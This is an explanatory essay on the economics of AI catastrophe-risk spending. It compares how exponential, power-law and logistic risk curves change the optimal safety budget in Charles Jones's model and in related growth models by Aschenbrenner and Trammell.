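# How the assumed shape of the risk curve changes optimal AI safety budgets when the local elasticity is held fixed

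## How an optimal safety budget is calculated, and what a local elasticity tells us

Economists who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) weigh the consumption a society gives up to fund safety research, testing and oversight against the resulting fall in the chance of a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or something about as bad, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. The optimal safety budget is the one at which another dollar buys a reduction in risk worth exactly a dollar. Calculating it requires a value for survival, an estimate of the risk, and a risk curve, often called a hazard function. The curve links the safety share (s), the fraction of gross domestic product (GDP) spent on reducing AI catastrophe risk each year, to the catastrophe risk, R(s), the probability of an AI catastrophe over the period in question. Nobody has measured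 such a curve for AI, so modellers have to choose one.

The choice of risk curve greatly affects the optimal budget. Suppose a country spends 0.1% of its GDP on AI safety and faces a 1% risk of catastrophe over the coming decade, and that a 1% increase in safety spending would lower that risk by a relative 0.01%, from 1% to 0.9999%. The optimal budget is about 1.2% of GDP if the risk follows a power law and about 20% if it follows an exponential curve. The budgets differ by a factor of almost eighteen even though both curves have the same current risk and the same response to a small increase in spending. Gilson (2026), in an interview article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of United States GDP at a little over $310 billion, so the two budgets there would be about $360 billion and more than $6 trillion a year. Both budgets are calculated from illustrative inputs using a model by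 Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and do not come from a published study.

### Jones's one-period model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high. American agencies value preventing one expected death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That figure is a willingness to pay for removing the whole risk. Real spending removes only part of it, so Jones calculates the budget with a model that accounts for this.

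A single representative agent has an income y for one period of T years, where T is perhaps 5 or 10. The agent spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x, which yields utility u(c). At the end of the period a one-time catastrophe strikes with probability R(x). If it does not strike, the agent goes on to enjoy future lifetime utility V, which a factor β discounts to the present. The agent chooses x to maximise

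u(c) + (1 − R(x)) × βV.

Now move one small unit of income from consumption to safety. The agent loses the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c). The agent gains the fall in risk that the unit buys, −R′(x), times the discounted value of the future that the fall protects. So long as the gain exceeds the loss it pays to move another unit, and at the best interior budget the two are equal:

u′(c) = −R′(x) × βV.

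This is the model's first-order condition. It has a corner case in which the agent should spend nothing because the first unit of spending already costs more than it is worth. This happens in Jones's simulations when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expresses the condition in dollars in Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (the year on the title slide must be wrong, since the slides discuss a 2025 paper). In his slides, the slope −R′(x) at the optimum equals one over the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, spending per person should rise until the last dollar cuts each person's risk of death by one in ten million.

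To bring in the elasticity, multiply both sides of the first-order condition by x, multiply and divide the right-hand side by R, and then divide through by u′(c)c. Since x/c equals s/(1 − s), the result is

s/(1 − s) = η × R × βV/(u′(c)c),

where η = −R′(x)x/R(x). The elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in safety spending, measured at a stated point on the curve. The last factor is the value of the remaining future in multiples of one year's consumption. Safety spending relative to consumption thus equals the responsiveness of the risk, times the size of the risk, times the value of life.

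Several assumptions stand behind this tidy product. The agent is selfish: V covers only the remaining lives of people now alive, though Jones shows that a term for future generations can simply join it. Income does not depend on safety spending, and AI arrives regardless. Lashkari doubts that one can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development so cleanly, since most proposals for reducing the risk also bear on how AI develops. And a value of life that people reveal when they buy safer cars has to carry over to the death of everyone at once. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that this treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and that governments do not behave as if they believed it. From American spending on asteroid defence she backs out an implied value of about $0.75 million a life, against the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years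 from now. (Her estimate rests on constant returns to spending, which is itself an assumption about the shape of a risk curve.)

### The rough calculation and what it leaves out

Jones fills in the three factors with numbers that he regards as low. For the elasticity he takes 0.01, because it seems plausible to him that one percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent. For the risk he takes 1% over two decades. For the value of life he divides $10 million by consumption per person of $56,000, which gives about 180. Then

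0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and solving s/(1 − s) = 0.018 gives a safety share of 1.77%, or 1.8% again after rounding.

Jones has become more cautious about this number. His January 2025 draft called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", and by March he had changed the phrase to "could be optimal". In his July 2025 slides he reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, but he returned to the original pair in his August slides. Only the product of the two enters the formula, so a tenfold increase in one cancels a tenfold decrease in the other. But an elasticity that can change tenfold between March and July is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Jones ends the July slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending.

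The calculation also has a logical gap that would remain even if the elasticity were known exactly. The first-order condition holds at the optimum, so it requires the elasticity, risk and consumption at the optimal budget, but researchers can only hope to estimate their values at the present budget. Jones notes that the rough calculation ignores how all three change with spending, but says it is still informative.

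Whether the rough calculation is informative depends on the risk curve. In the opening example, the country starts with an elasticity of 0.01. Under the power law, the elasticity stays at 0.01 however much the country spends, and the risk hardly changes, so the current values closely approximate those at the optimum. Under the exponential curve, the elasticity grows in proportion to spending. When the safety share reaches 20.5%, the elasticity is 2.05, about 200 times its starting value, and the risk has fallen from 1% to 0.13%. The product of elasticity and risk is then about 27 times its starting value, so the rough calculation misses nearly all of the budget.

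Lashkari's comparison of two calculations in Jones's own paper shows a similar difference. With a risk of 1%, the rough approach gives annual spending of 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person, though Lashkari put question marks over the 0.01. The calibrated model gives 0.16 × $86,000, or close to $14,000. Most of the difference comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the calibrated optimum. Jones did not observe that value either; it follows from the exponential curve and parameters he assumed.

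### Fixing the utility function and the value of survival

To compare curves fairly one has to hold everything else still. The calculations from here on use Jones's utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − θ)/(1 − θ),

with θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, equal to 2, and with income equal to 1. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than not, and drops out when one differentiates. With θ = 2 marginal utility is c^(−2), so each one percent fall in consumption makes the remaining consumption about two percent more precious at the margin. Consumption is 1 − s, and the first-order condition becomes

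(1 − s)^(−2) = −R′(s) × W.

The left-hand side is the cost of another unit of safety. It is 1 when the country spends nothing on safety, 1.02 at a safety share of 1%, and 1.56 at 20%. When the optimal budget is small, its size therefore depends almost entirely on how fast −R′(s) declines. When it is large, the rising cost also limits it substantially.

The benefit scale, W, is the discounted value of surviving, in units of consumption at its marginal value when nothing goes to safety. Jones's baseline implies a W of about 122. He starts from 180, keeps three quarters of it because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live has only 30 left when the risk arrives a decade later, and discounts at 1% a year for ten years:

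180 × 0.75 × 0.99^10 = 122.

Put into his exponential curve, this value reproduces his baseline budget of 15.8% of GDP.

W could reasonably be higher or lower than 122. Jones considers including one future generation the size of the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, which triples W to about 366. Dividing the $10 million by GDP per person instead of consumption per person would lower the starting figure from 180 to 118. Chevalier's asteroid benchmark would cut W to about a tenth of its value.

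The units may justify a further tenfold cut. When Jones explains his model informally, he spreads the willingness to pay over the ten or twenty years in which the catastrophe might happen. His footnote on the effectiveness of spending also measures the budget against ten years of income. The value of survival should then be measured in ten-year incomes too, which turns 122 years of consumption into 12.2 periods and makes W 12.2. His equations for the optimal budget do not make this division. This is an inference from the equations that Jones does not concede, but a check in dollars shows why it deserves attention. At a safety share of 0.1%, one percent more spending costs the United States about $310 million a year. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which for 340 million Americans means 340 expected deaths averted. If the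 country pays once, that comes to $0.9 million per life, far below the official $10 million. If it pays every year for ten years, it comes to about $9 million per life, close to the official figure.

The natural main case is 122, because Jones's published numbers use it, and 12.2 is the cautious alternative. Using 12.2 lowers both budgets in the opening example, to about 0.12% of GDP under the power law and 1.7% under the exponential curve. The two budgets still differ by a factor of fourteen.

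### Matching curves at one point

The calibration point, s0, is the safety share at which one takes the level and the elasticity of risk as known. In the running example s0 is 0.1% of GDP, R(s0) is 1% and η is 0.01. All three are illustrative. The slope of the curve follows from them:

−R′(s0) = η × R(s0)/s0 = 0.01 × 0.01/0.001 = 0.1.

So an additional 0.1% of GDP would cut the risk by about 0.01 percentage points if the slope stayed as it is.

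From the slope one can calculate the marginal benefit ratio, m0: the value of the risk removed by one more unit of spending at the calibration point, divided by the cost of that unit. In the notation above,

m0 = −R′(s0) × W × (1 − s0)^2.

With W = 122, this gives a ratio of 0.1 × 122 × 0.998, or about 12.2, and with W = 12.2 it gives about 1.2. A ratio above one means that spending a little more is worthwhile. It does not determine the optimal budget, because it describes only one point on the curve and the optimum lies at another.

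Matched curves differ in shape but have the same risk and the same elasticity at the calibration point. Three shapes are of interest. On an exponential curve, each additional unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk. On a power-law curve, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk. On a logistic curve, spending barely reduces the risk until it approaches the amount the problem requires, then the risk falls steeply and levels off.

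Matching comes down to counting parameters. The level and the slope at s0 are two facts, and two facts pin down a curve with two parameters. The simplest exponential curve has a starting risk A and a rate of decline a:

R(s) = A × e^(−as).

Its elasticity is a × s, so an elasticity of 0.01 at s0 = 0.001 requires a = 10, and the level then requires A = 1.01%. The simplest power law,

R(s) = R(s0) × (s/s0)^(−b),

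has a constant elasticity b, so b = 0.01. Nothing is left to choose in either case. Solving the first-order condition with W = 122 gives the safety shares from the opening example, 20.5% for the exponential curve and 1.16% for the power law.

The two local facts do not determine a single budget if the curve has three parameters, even within a chosen family. A logistic curve has a height, a steepness and a midpoint, and many combinations of the three give a curve that passes through the same point with the same slope. An exponential curve has a third parameter if it includes a floor, a part of the risk that no amount of spending removes, as Jones's version does. Choosing a budget for such curves requires a third piece of information, such as how much of the risk is removable or roughly how much money the problem would take to solve.

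A slightly larger experiment would not settle which curve is right. If the country doubles its safety spending from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, the exponential curve gives a risk of 0.990% and the power law gives 0.993%. No one can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within three thousandths of a percentage point. The curves differ widely at 20% of GDP, where they give 0.14% and 0.95%, but by then the country has already made the spending decision that the experiment was supposed to inform.

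### Hazard rates and probabilities

Some models, such as Jones's, apply the risk curve to the probability of catastrophe over a whole period. Others apply it to a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The elasticities of these two quantities generally differ, so comparing the two kinds of model requires converting one elasticity to the other.

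Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works with monthly hazard rates and gives the conversion. One adds the monthly hazards together, so twelve months at 0.01 each make a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. That corresponds to a chance of roughly 11% that the catastrophe strikes at some point in those twelve months. The general rule is

R = 1 − e^(−H).

The probability of catastrophe is lower than the cumulative hazard, H, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The gap is tiny at low risk, where a 1% probability corresponds to H = 0.01005, but it grows as risk rises. A 75% probability, which Gan takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, corresponds to H = ln 4, or 1.386.

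Differentiating the rule gives the relation between the elasticities. The elasticity of the probability equals the elasticity of the cumulative hazard times

H × e^(−H)/(1 − e^(−H)).

This factor is 0.995 when the risk is 1%, 0.86 when it is 25%, and 0.46 when it is 75%. At a 75% risk, cutting the hazard by one percent therefore cuts the probability of catastrophe by less than half a percent, because in many cases where one disaster is prevented, another follows.

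The effect appears in the results of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), where a regulator moves computing power from an AI company's customers to its safety research. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The research is about equally productive in both, reducing cumulative hazard by 49% in the first and 48% in the second. Measured by probability, the reductions are 32% and 44%, which makes the research look more productive where there is less danger. Nearly all of that difference comes from converting between hazard and probability.

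With a risk of 1%, as in the running example, the correction is 0.5% of the elasticity. This is far smaller than the uncertainty about the elasticity, and applying a curve to the hazard or to the probability gives almost the same result. With a risk of 25% or more, the choice matters, because a hazard that falls exponentially with spending does not produce a probability that falls exponentially. Two modellers who both report an elasticity of 0.01 may then be describing different curves.

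## Exponential curves: each unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining risk

On the exponential curve R(s) = A × e^(−as), with a = 10 as in the running example, each further 1% of GDP removes 9.5% of the remaining risk, and the risk halves with every 6.9% of GDP. The first 1% of GDP lowers the risk from 1.01% to 0.91%. Adding 1% of GDP to a budget of 20% of GDP lowers it from 0.137% to 0.124%.

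Each additional dollar removes less risk in absolute terms as the remaining risk shrinks, because −R′(s) = a × R(s). The elasticity, a × s, still rises with spending, because a given sum always removes the same share of the remaining risk and one percent of a larger budget is a larger sum.

### Safety research as a search

The best reason to expect an exponential curve comes from treating safety research as a search. Suppose that a single discovery would make advanced AI safe, and that each small unit of spending has the same chance of finding it, however many units have already failed. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability that the discovery is still missing is 0.999^1000, or 37%, after 1,000 units and 14% after 2,000. As the units get smaller, the probability that it is still missing after spending s approaches e^(−as), where a is the chance of success per unit of spending.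 If the probability of catastrophe is A until someone makes the discovery and zero afterward, the overall risk is Ae^(−as), which is the exponential curve.

Two other set-ups also produce an exponential curve. In the first, safeguards are layered, and each layer costs the same and stops half of the failures that reach it, so n layers let through (1/2)^n of the failures. In the second, every hidden flaw has the same chance of being found in each round of testing. The expected number of undiscovered flaws then falls exponentially, and so does the risk if it is proportional to that number.

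All of these stories assume independence, and that is the easiest part to doubt. Researchers try the promising ideas first instead of drawing them at random. A long run of failures is also evidence that the problem is hard, which should lower estimates of the next unit's chance of success. Safeguards that the same people built on the same system can fail together. The stories also require each dollar to keep buying the same amount of useful effort. Jones calculates a budget of 15.8% of GDP, which for the United States is almost $5 trillion a year, and the last trillion would probably not hire researchers as good as the first did.

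However, later work may be more productive than earlier work, because failed attempts rule out dead ends and leave behind tools. If this roughly cancels the tendency for later work to be less productive, the risk curve is exponential. An exponential curve is therefore a sensible starting assumption, but this reasoning is not evidence that the two effects do cancel.

One property of the curve matters a good deal for budgets. Its slope at zero is finite, so the first unit of spending can fail to pay for itself. The marginal benefit ratio of that first unit is

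m = a × A × W,

and if m is below one the optimal budget is zero. If m is above one, taking logarithms of the first-order condition gives

ln(m) − as = −2 × ln(1 − s),

and since −ln(1 − s) is close to s when s is small,

s ≈ ln(m)/(a + 2).

In the running example with W = 122, m is 12.3 and the approximation gives a budget of 20.9% of GDP, against an exact answer of 20.5%. Because the budget depends on the logarithm of m, a tenfold cut in the value of survival lowers it by a roughly fixed amount, here ln(10)/12, or about 19 percentage points. Reducing W from 122 to 12.2 therefore shrinks the budget to 1.7% of GDP. On a curve with a smaller starting budget, the same cut reduces the budget to zero.

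### Jones's curve with a floor

Jones's version allows for risk that money cannot remove:

R(s) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αs).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is the rate at which that removable part declines. Unlimited spending would lower the risk to its floor, (1 − φ)δ0. Jones adopts the form "to make additional progress" and does not argue for it.

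It is hard to have any intuition about α directly, so Jones sets it through another parameter, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Suppose that the catastrophe, if it comes, comes after T years. One year's GDP is then a share 1/T of the income of the whole period, so ξ has to satisfy e^(−α/T) = 1 − ξ. Solving for α gives

α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

In the baseline δ0 is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is 10 years. That makes α equal to 6.93, and the curve becomes

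R(s) = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93s).

In the baseline, according to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That amounts to 10% of GDP each year over the decade.

The floor changes how the elasticity behaves. It is now αs multiplied by the removable part's share of the remaining risk:

η = αs × φe^(−αs)/(1 − φ + φe^(−αs)).

The first factor grows with spending while the second shrinks. With φ = 0.5, the elasticity peaks at 0.278 when the safety share is 18.4%, then falls towards zero. Without the floor, the same rate of decline would give an elasticity of 1.10 at Jones's optimal budget, four times the value he reports.

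### The budgets Jones obtains

In Jones's baseline, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time. The budgets, remaining risks and elasticities in the table below are his. The last column is the marginal benefit ratio of the first unit of spending, calculated from his parameters as αφδ0W.

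| Assumption | Optimal budget (% of GDP) | Remaining risk (%) | Elasticity at the optimum | First-unit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 | 4.2 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 | 2.1 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 | 8.5 |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 | 1.7 |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 | 6.8 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 | 1.4 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.237 | 9.8 |
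| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 | 2.1 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 6.3 |
| T = 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 | 2.6 |
| T = 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 5.1 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 | 15.5 |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the budget, because buying a lot of safety becomes worthwhile. Raising it again to 0.8 lowers the budget from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the country removes most of the risk it can remove before its spending reaches 15.8%.

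In the row for future generations, Jones reports a budget of 29.5%, but tripling W to 366, as he describes, would give 27.4%. A budget of 29.5% corresponds to a W of about 448, which is the present generation's 122 plus a future generation worth twice the full 180, discounted for ten years but with no deduction for ageing. The other eleven budgets follow from his stated parameters.

To allow for uncertainty Jones also ran a Monte Carlo exercise, which means solving the model many times with parameters drawn at random. He made 10 million draws, with every value in each range equally likely:

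- a starting risk between 0% and 2%
- φ between 0 and 1
- ξ between 0 and 0.99
- a value of life between $5 million and $15 million
- a period of 5 to 20 years

The average optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and lowered the share of runs with no spending to 15.0%. Letting the starting risk go as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7% and lowered that share to 12.8%.

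Fewer than 2% of the selfish runs have a budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. Jones remarks in a footnote that spending responds very steeply to the key parameters, and the exponential form is a large part of the reason. At the baseline rate of decline, a budget of 1% of GDP is optimal if the first unit of spending is worth just 9% more than it costs. Each further unit is only slightly less effective than the one before, so once the first is worth buying, many more are too.

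The Monte Carlo exercise does not test the choice of curve. The draws vary the curve's height, floor and rate of decline, but all 10 million runs use an exponential with a floor. The 65.1% is therefore the share of exponential curves, within ranges that Jones picked, that justify spending 1% of GDP. Readers can easily mistake this for a 65% chance that spending 1% is right, and Gilson's article reports the simulations without mentioning the form of the curve.

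### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

By Jones's numbers, the baseline budget also costs nearly four times what the risk reduction is worth, a problem unrelated to the shape of the curve. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. His optimal budget takes 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. It removes two thirds of the removable risk, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

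The mismatch seems to come from the missing division by ten that separates W = 122 from W = 12.2. The rate of decline, 6.93, contains the factor T = 10, so the curve credits the country with ten years of safety work, but the utility of consumption enters the problem only once. If one writes the decade out year by year, the agent gives up consumption ten times and the condition becomes

10 × (1 − s)^(−2) = −R′(s) × 122.

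Dividing through by ten gives the usual condition with W = 12.2. The 122 already includes adjustments for ageing and discounting, and this division is separate from them.

With W = 122, the first unit of spending is worth 6.93 × 0.5% × 122, or 4.2 times its cost. With W = 12.2, it is worth only 0.42 times its cost, so the optimal budget at Jones's baseline is zero. In dollars, giving up 1% of consumption for ten years costs the average American about $5,600. It lowers the risk of death by about 0.035 percentage points, which is worth about $2,350 at $7.5 million per life, discounted for ten years. Discounting the later payments as well, at Jones's rate of 1% a year, raises the ratio of benefit to cost only from 0.42 to 0.44.

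Treating the budget as a single year's spending, in line with the one-time investment described in Jones's slides, would not restore the result. It would then be correct to count only one year's cost, but each percent of GDP would also buy only one year of safety work. The rate of decline would drop from 6.93 to 0.69, and the first-unit ratio would again be 0.69 × 0.5% × 122, or 0.42.

Applying the correction to the rest of the table means dividing each first-unit ratio by the number of years in the period. Only one case stays above one, the case that counts a future generation, and its budget falls from 29.5% to 4.9% of GDP. The case with ξ = 0.8 just misses, at 0.98. In the Monte Carlo exercise the share of runs with no spending rises from a third to roughly 85%. (That estimate comes from integrating numerically over Jones's ranges, a method that reproduces his 33.1% when the cost counts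 only once.)

Jones did not produce these corrected figures, and he may have an answer to them. No correction or reply seems to have appeared. The March 2025 paper took its treatment of units from the January draft, and the July and August slides kept the same calibration. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published version, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Chevalier's comment disputes the paper's value of life but not its number of years. By January 2026 Gilson was repeating the average of just over 8%.

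In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from May 2026, Jones repeats his informal estimate, which does spread the cost over two decades. It comes to about 5% of GDP a year before allowing for how effective the spending would be. He also says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which is far less than the paper's 15.8%.

Large budgets can still be right after the correction. Cutting W tenfold has the same effect on the first-order condition as cutting the starting risk tenfold, so with the corrected W, Jones's 15.8% is the right budget for a starting risk of 10% instead of 1%. With a starting risk of 5% the budget is 8.3%, and it reaches zero only when the risk falls below about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though they were not necessarily thinking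 of the next ten years. Someone who accepts those estimates can still justify a budget of Jones's size, but his deliberately low 1% is too small to support one, at least on a purely selfish calculation. W = 122 is still needed for comparison with the published results, but 12.2 seems a better guide to what a country should spend over a decade.

### Extrapolating from a small effect

The usual objection to the exponential curve is that its proportional returns never diminish. In the running example, the evidence covers a change of 1% of the present budget, but the curve implies that a budget 205 times as large would remove 87% of the risk. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the last dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the first.

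The exponential curve's rate of decline is constant only per dollar. A defender can reasonably argue that every curve extrapolates, and that a constant rate assumes the least because it builds in neither a slowdown nor an acceleration. But someone who thinks in doublings of the budget would say the same of a constant effect per doubling, which produces a very different curve.

The floor answers part of the complaint by limiting how much of the risk spending can remove. The size of the effect depends on φ. If only half of the present risk in the running example is removable, that half has to decline twice as fast, at a rate of 20, to keep the elasticity at 0.01. With W = 122, the optimal budget then drops from 20.5% to 11.4% of GDP. If only a tenth of the risk is removable, the rate has to be 100 and the budget is 2.6%. With W = 12.2, the three budgets are 1.7%, 1.0% and 0.3%. The current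 risk and the elasticity are the same in every case. The budget is smaller when less of the risk is removable because the country needs less spending to remove most of that part.

Nobody has measured φ for AI, and Jones's Monte Carlo exercise reflects this by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Comparison with other hazards helps a little. Chevalier observes that we may eventually be almost certain to deflect an asteroid detected years in advance, which would put φ for such asteroids close to 1. She considers the technology for reducing AI risk much less well defined. She also points out that if one country holds back its AI development, others may respond in ways that increase the risk, and domestic spending may be unable to remove the added risk. Jones's description of the danger suggests another reason for a floor under the risk. He worries both about people who use AI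 to design a virus and about a superintelligence that escapes control, and a complete technical solution to the second problem could leave much of the first in place.

Even with a floor, the removable part of the risk still declines at a constant rate. Jones sets this rate by assuming that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate 50% of the removable risk. This does not fit well with his rough calculation, which takes an elasticity of at least 0.01 as plausible. On his baseline curve, the elasticity is only 0.0035 when safety spending is 0.1% of GDP, and it does not reach 0.01 until spending is close to 0.3%. For the elasticity to be 0.01 at 0.1% of GDP, with half the risk removable, a year's GDP would have to eliminate 86% of the removable risk.

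## Power-law curves: each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk

Someone who thinks in doublings of the budget would draw the risk curve as a power law:

R(s) = R(s0) × (s/s0)^(−η).

With the running example's constant elasticity of 0.01, each doubling of spending multiplies the risk by 2^(−0.01), or 0.993, which removes 0.7% of it. For the United States, going from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP costs an extra $31 billion a year, while going from 10% to 20% costs an extra $3.1 trillion a year for the same 0.7% reduction.

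The effect of another dollar is the slope of the curve, η × R(s)/s. Doubling spending hardly changes the risk, R(s), so it roughly halves this effect. On the matched exponential curve, doubling spending from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP lowers the effect of another dollar by only 1%.

That is why the power law leads to a much smaller budget. If one ignores the rising cost of giving up consumption, the first-order condition becomes

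s ≈ s0 × m0^(1/(1 + η)),

where m0 is the marginal benefit ratio at the calibration point. With W = 122 the ratio is 12.2 and the approximation gives a budget of 1.19% of GDP, against an exact answer of 1.16%. The exponent is close to one, so the budget is almost proportional to the value of survival. Cutting W tenfold therefore cuts the budget about tenfold, whereas on the exponential curve it subtracts a roughly fixed amount.

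### Buying the cheapest measures first

The best argument for a power law is that a sensible country buys the cheapest safety measures first. Suppose every measure removes the same share of the remaining risk, and as many measures cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, and so on upward. After buying everything in one cost band, the country has to multiply its total spending by about ten to buy everything in the next. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore buys the same number of measures and removes the same share of the remaining risk. If the elasticity is 0.01, that share is 2.3%.

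A power-law curve requires more than diminishing returns. If all measures cost about the same, the order of purchase does not matter and the curve is exponential. If no measure costs more than $100 billion, the curve goes flat once the country has bought them all, and more spending cannot reduce the remaining risk. The elasticity stays constant only if costs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with no upper limit. Without a list of what AI safety measures cost, the even spread is a guess.

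### Constant elasticities in growth models

Economists have another reason to like constant elasticities, which is that they keep a model solvable as the economy grows. Leopold Aschenbrenner relied on them when he asked whether economic growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In his draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).

C is the economy's total consumption, which creates risk, and H is its total output of safety goods, from laboratory protection to arms-control treaties. The exponents ε and β are fixed elasticities, and δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, attribute the same formula to the 2020 version of the paper and add that other forms could replace it.

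At any moment, consumption is proportional to 1 − s and safety output to s, so the hazard is proportional to (1 − s)^ε × s^(−β). Its elasticity with respect to safety spending is β + ε × s/(1 − s). When the safety share s is small, the elasticity is very close to β and the curve is nearly a pure power law.

The power law is convenient for modelling a growing economy. If society keeps a fixed share of its workers and scientists on safety, consumption and safety output eventually grow at the same rate, and the hazard changes at ε − β times that rate. With growth of 3% a year and β larger than ε by 0.1, the hazard falls by 0.3% a year. If ε is larger than β, the hazard rises without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If Aschenbrenner had made the hazard fall exponentially with safety output, steady growth would lower it faster and faster, and the model would have no steady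 path to solve for.

His condition for the best split of workers also looks familiar. The ratio of safety workers to consumption workers should be

β × δ × v/(1 − ε × δ × v),

where v is the value of the future in multiples of current consumption. If consumption creates no risk, ε is zero and this is the formula behind Jones's rough calculation, with an elasticity that no longer depends on the budget.

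Under a power law the elasticity stays constant, but the risk and the value of life can still change, so the safety share can rise over time. Aschenbrenner builds on Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), who showed that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and buying additional days of life becomes relatively more attractive. In one of Aschenbrenner's cases, the share of workers who produce consumption goods shrinks towards zero. A power law therefore does not always lead to a small budget. The 1.16% in the running example also depends on an elasticity of 0.01 and today's value of life.

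None of this is evidence about AI. An assumption that makes a model of the next few centuries tractable may still predict poorly how much another $30 billion of safety spending would reduce the risk.

### Constant elasticity in consumption is nearly exponential in safety spending

The phrase "constant elasticity" can also describe a curve that behaves like an exponential. As a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* reports, David Thorstad objected to the 2020 model because technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, have a new model that they believe withstands his criticism. Its hazard rate is

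δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology, which also sets society's maximum possible consumption, and x is the share of that maximum that society consumes. The share it gives up, 1 − x, corresponds to the safety share s, though it covers bans on risky production as well as spending.

The elasticity of this hazard with respect to x is β, a constant. Its elasticity with respect to safety spending is β × s/(1 − s), which is close to zero when spending is small and grows with it. When s is small,

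(1 − s)^β ≈ e^(−βs).

Matching this curve to the running example requires a β of 9.99, almost the same as the exponential's rate of decline of 10. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate a much higher β, of at least about 87.) With safety spending at 5% of GDP, the risk is 0.61% on both this curve and the exponential, compared with 0.96% on the pure power law. At 20% of GDP, the risk is 0.11% on this curve, still close to the exponential's 0.14%.

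The budgets line up in the same way. For this curve the first-order condition has an exact solution,

s = 1 − m^(−1/(β + 1)),

where m is the marginal benefit ratio of the first unit of spending. With W = 122, m is 12.3 and the budget is 20.4% of GDP, against 20.5% for the exponential. A reader who filed the 2024 paper under power laws would expect a budget of about 1%.

As with the exponential, the first unit of safety spending also has only a finite effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner therefore spends nothing on safety while society is poor, and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, spending starts and the hazard falls from then on. In their simulation, which begins in 1949, spending starts after about a century. They concede that this pattern may be unappealing, since safety spending has grown from almost nothing over the last hundred years while the hazard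 has arguably risen.

An appendix repairs this by multiplying the hazard by (1 − (1 − x)^ε)/x, with ε between one half and one. The first dollar is then infinitely productive, as on a pure power law, but the risk at zero spending stays finite. With the values the authors plot, β = 2 and ε = 0.6, the hazard is proportional to

(1 − s) × (1 − s^0.6).

By coincidence, this curve's elasticity at 0.1% of GDP is 0.0107, almost exactly that of the running example. If the risk is 1% at that level of spending, it falls to 0.50% at 20% of GDP, roughly midway between the values given by the exponential and power-law curves. The change was meant to smooth out the early years of the simulation and leaves the model's long-run behaviour the same, but it matters a great deal for a country deciding how much to spend now.

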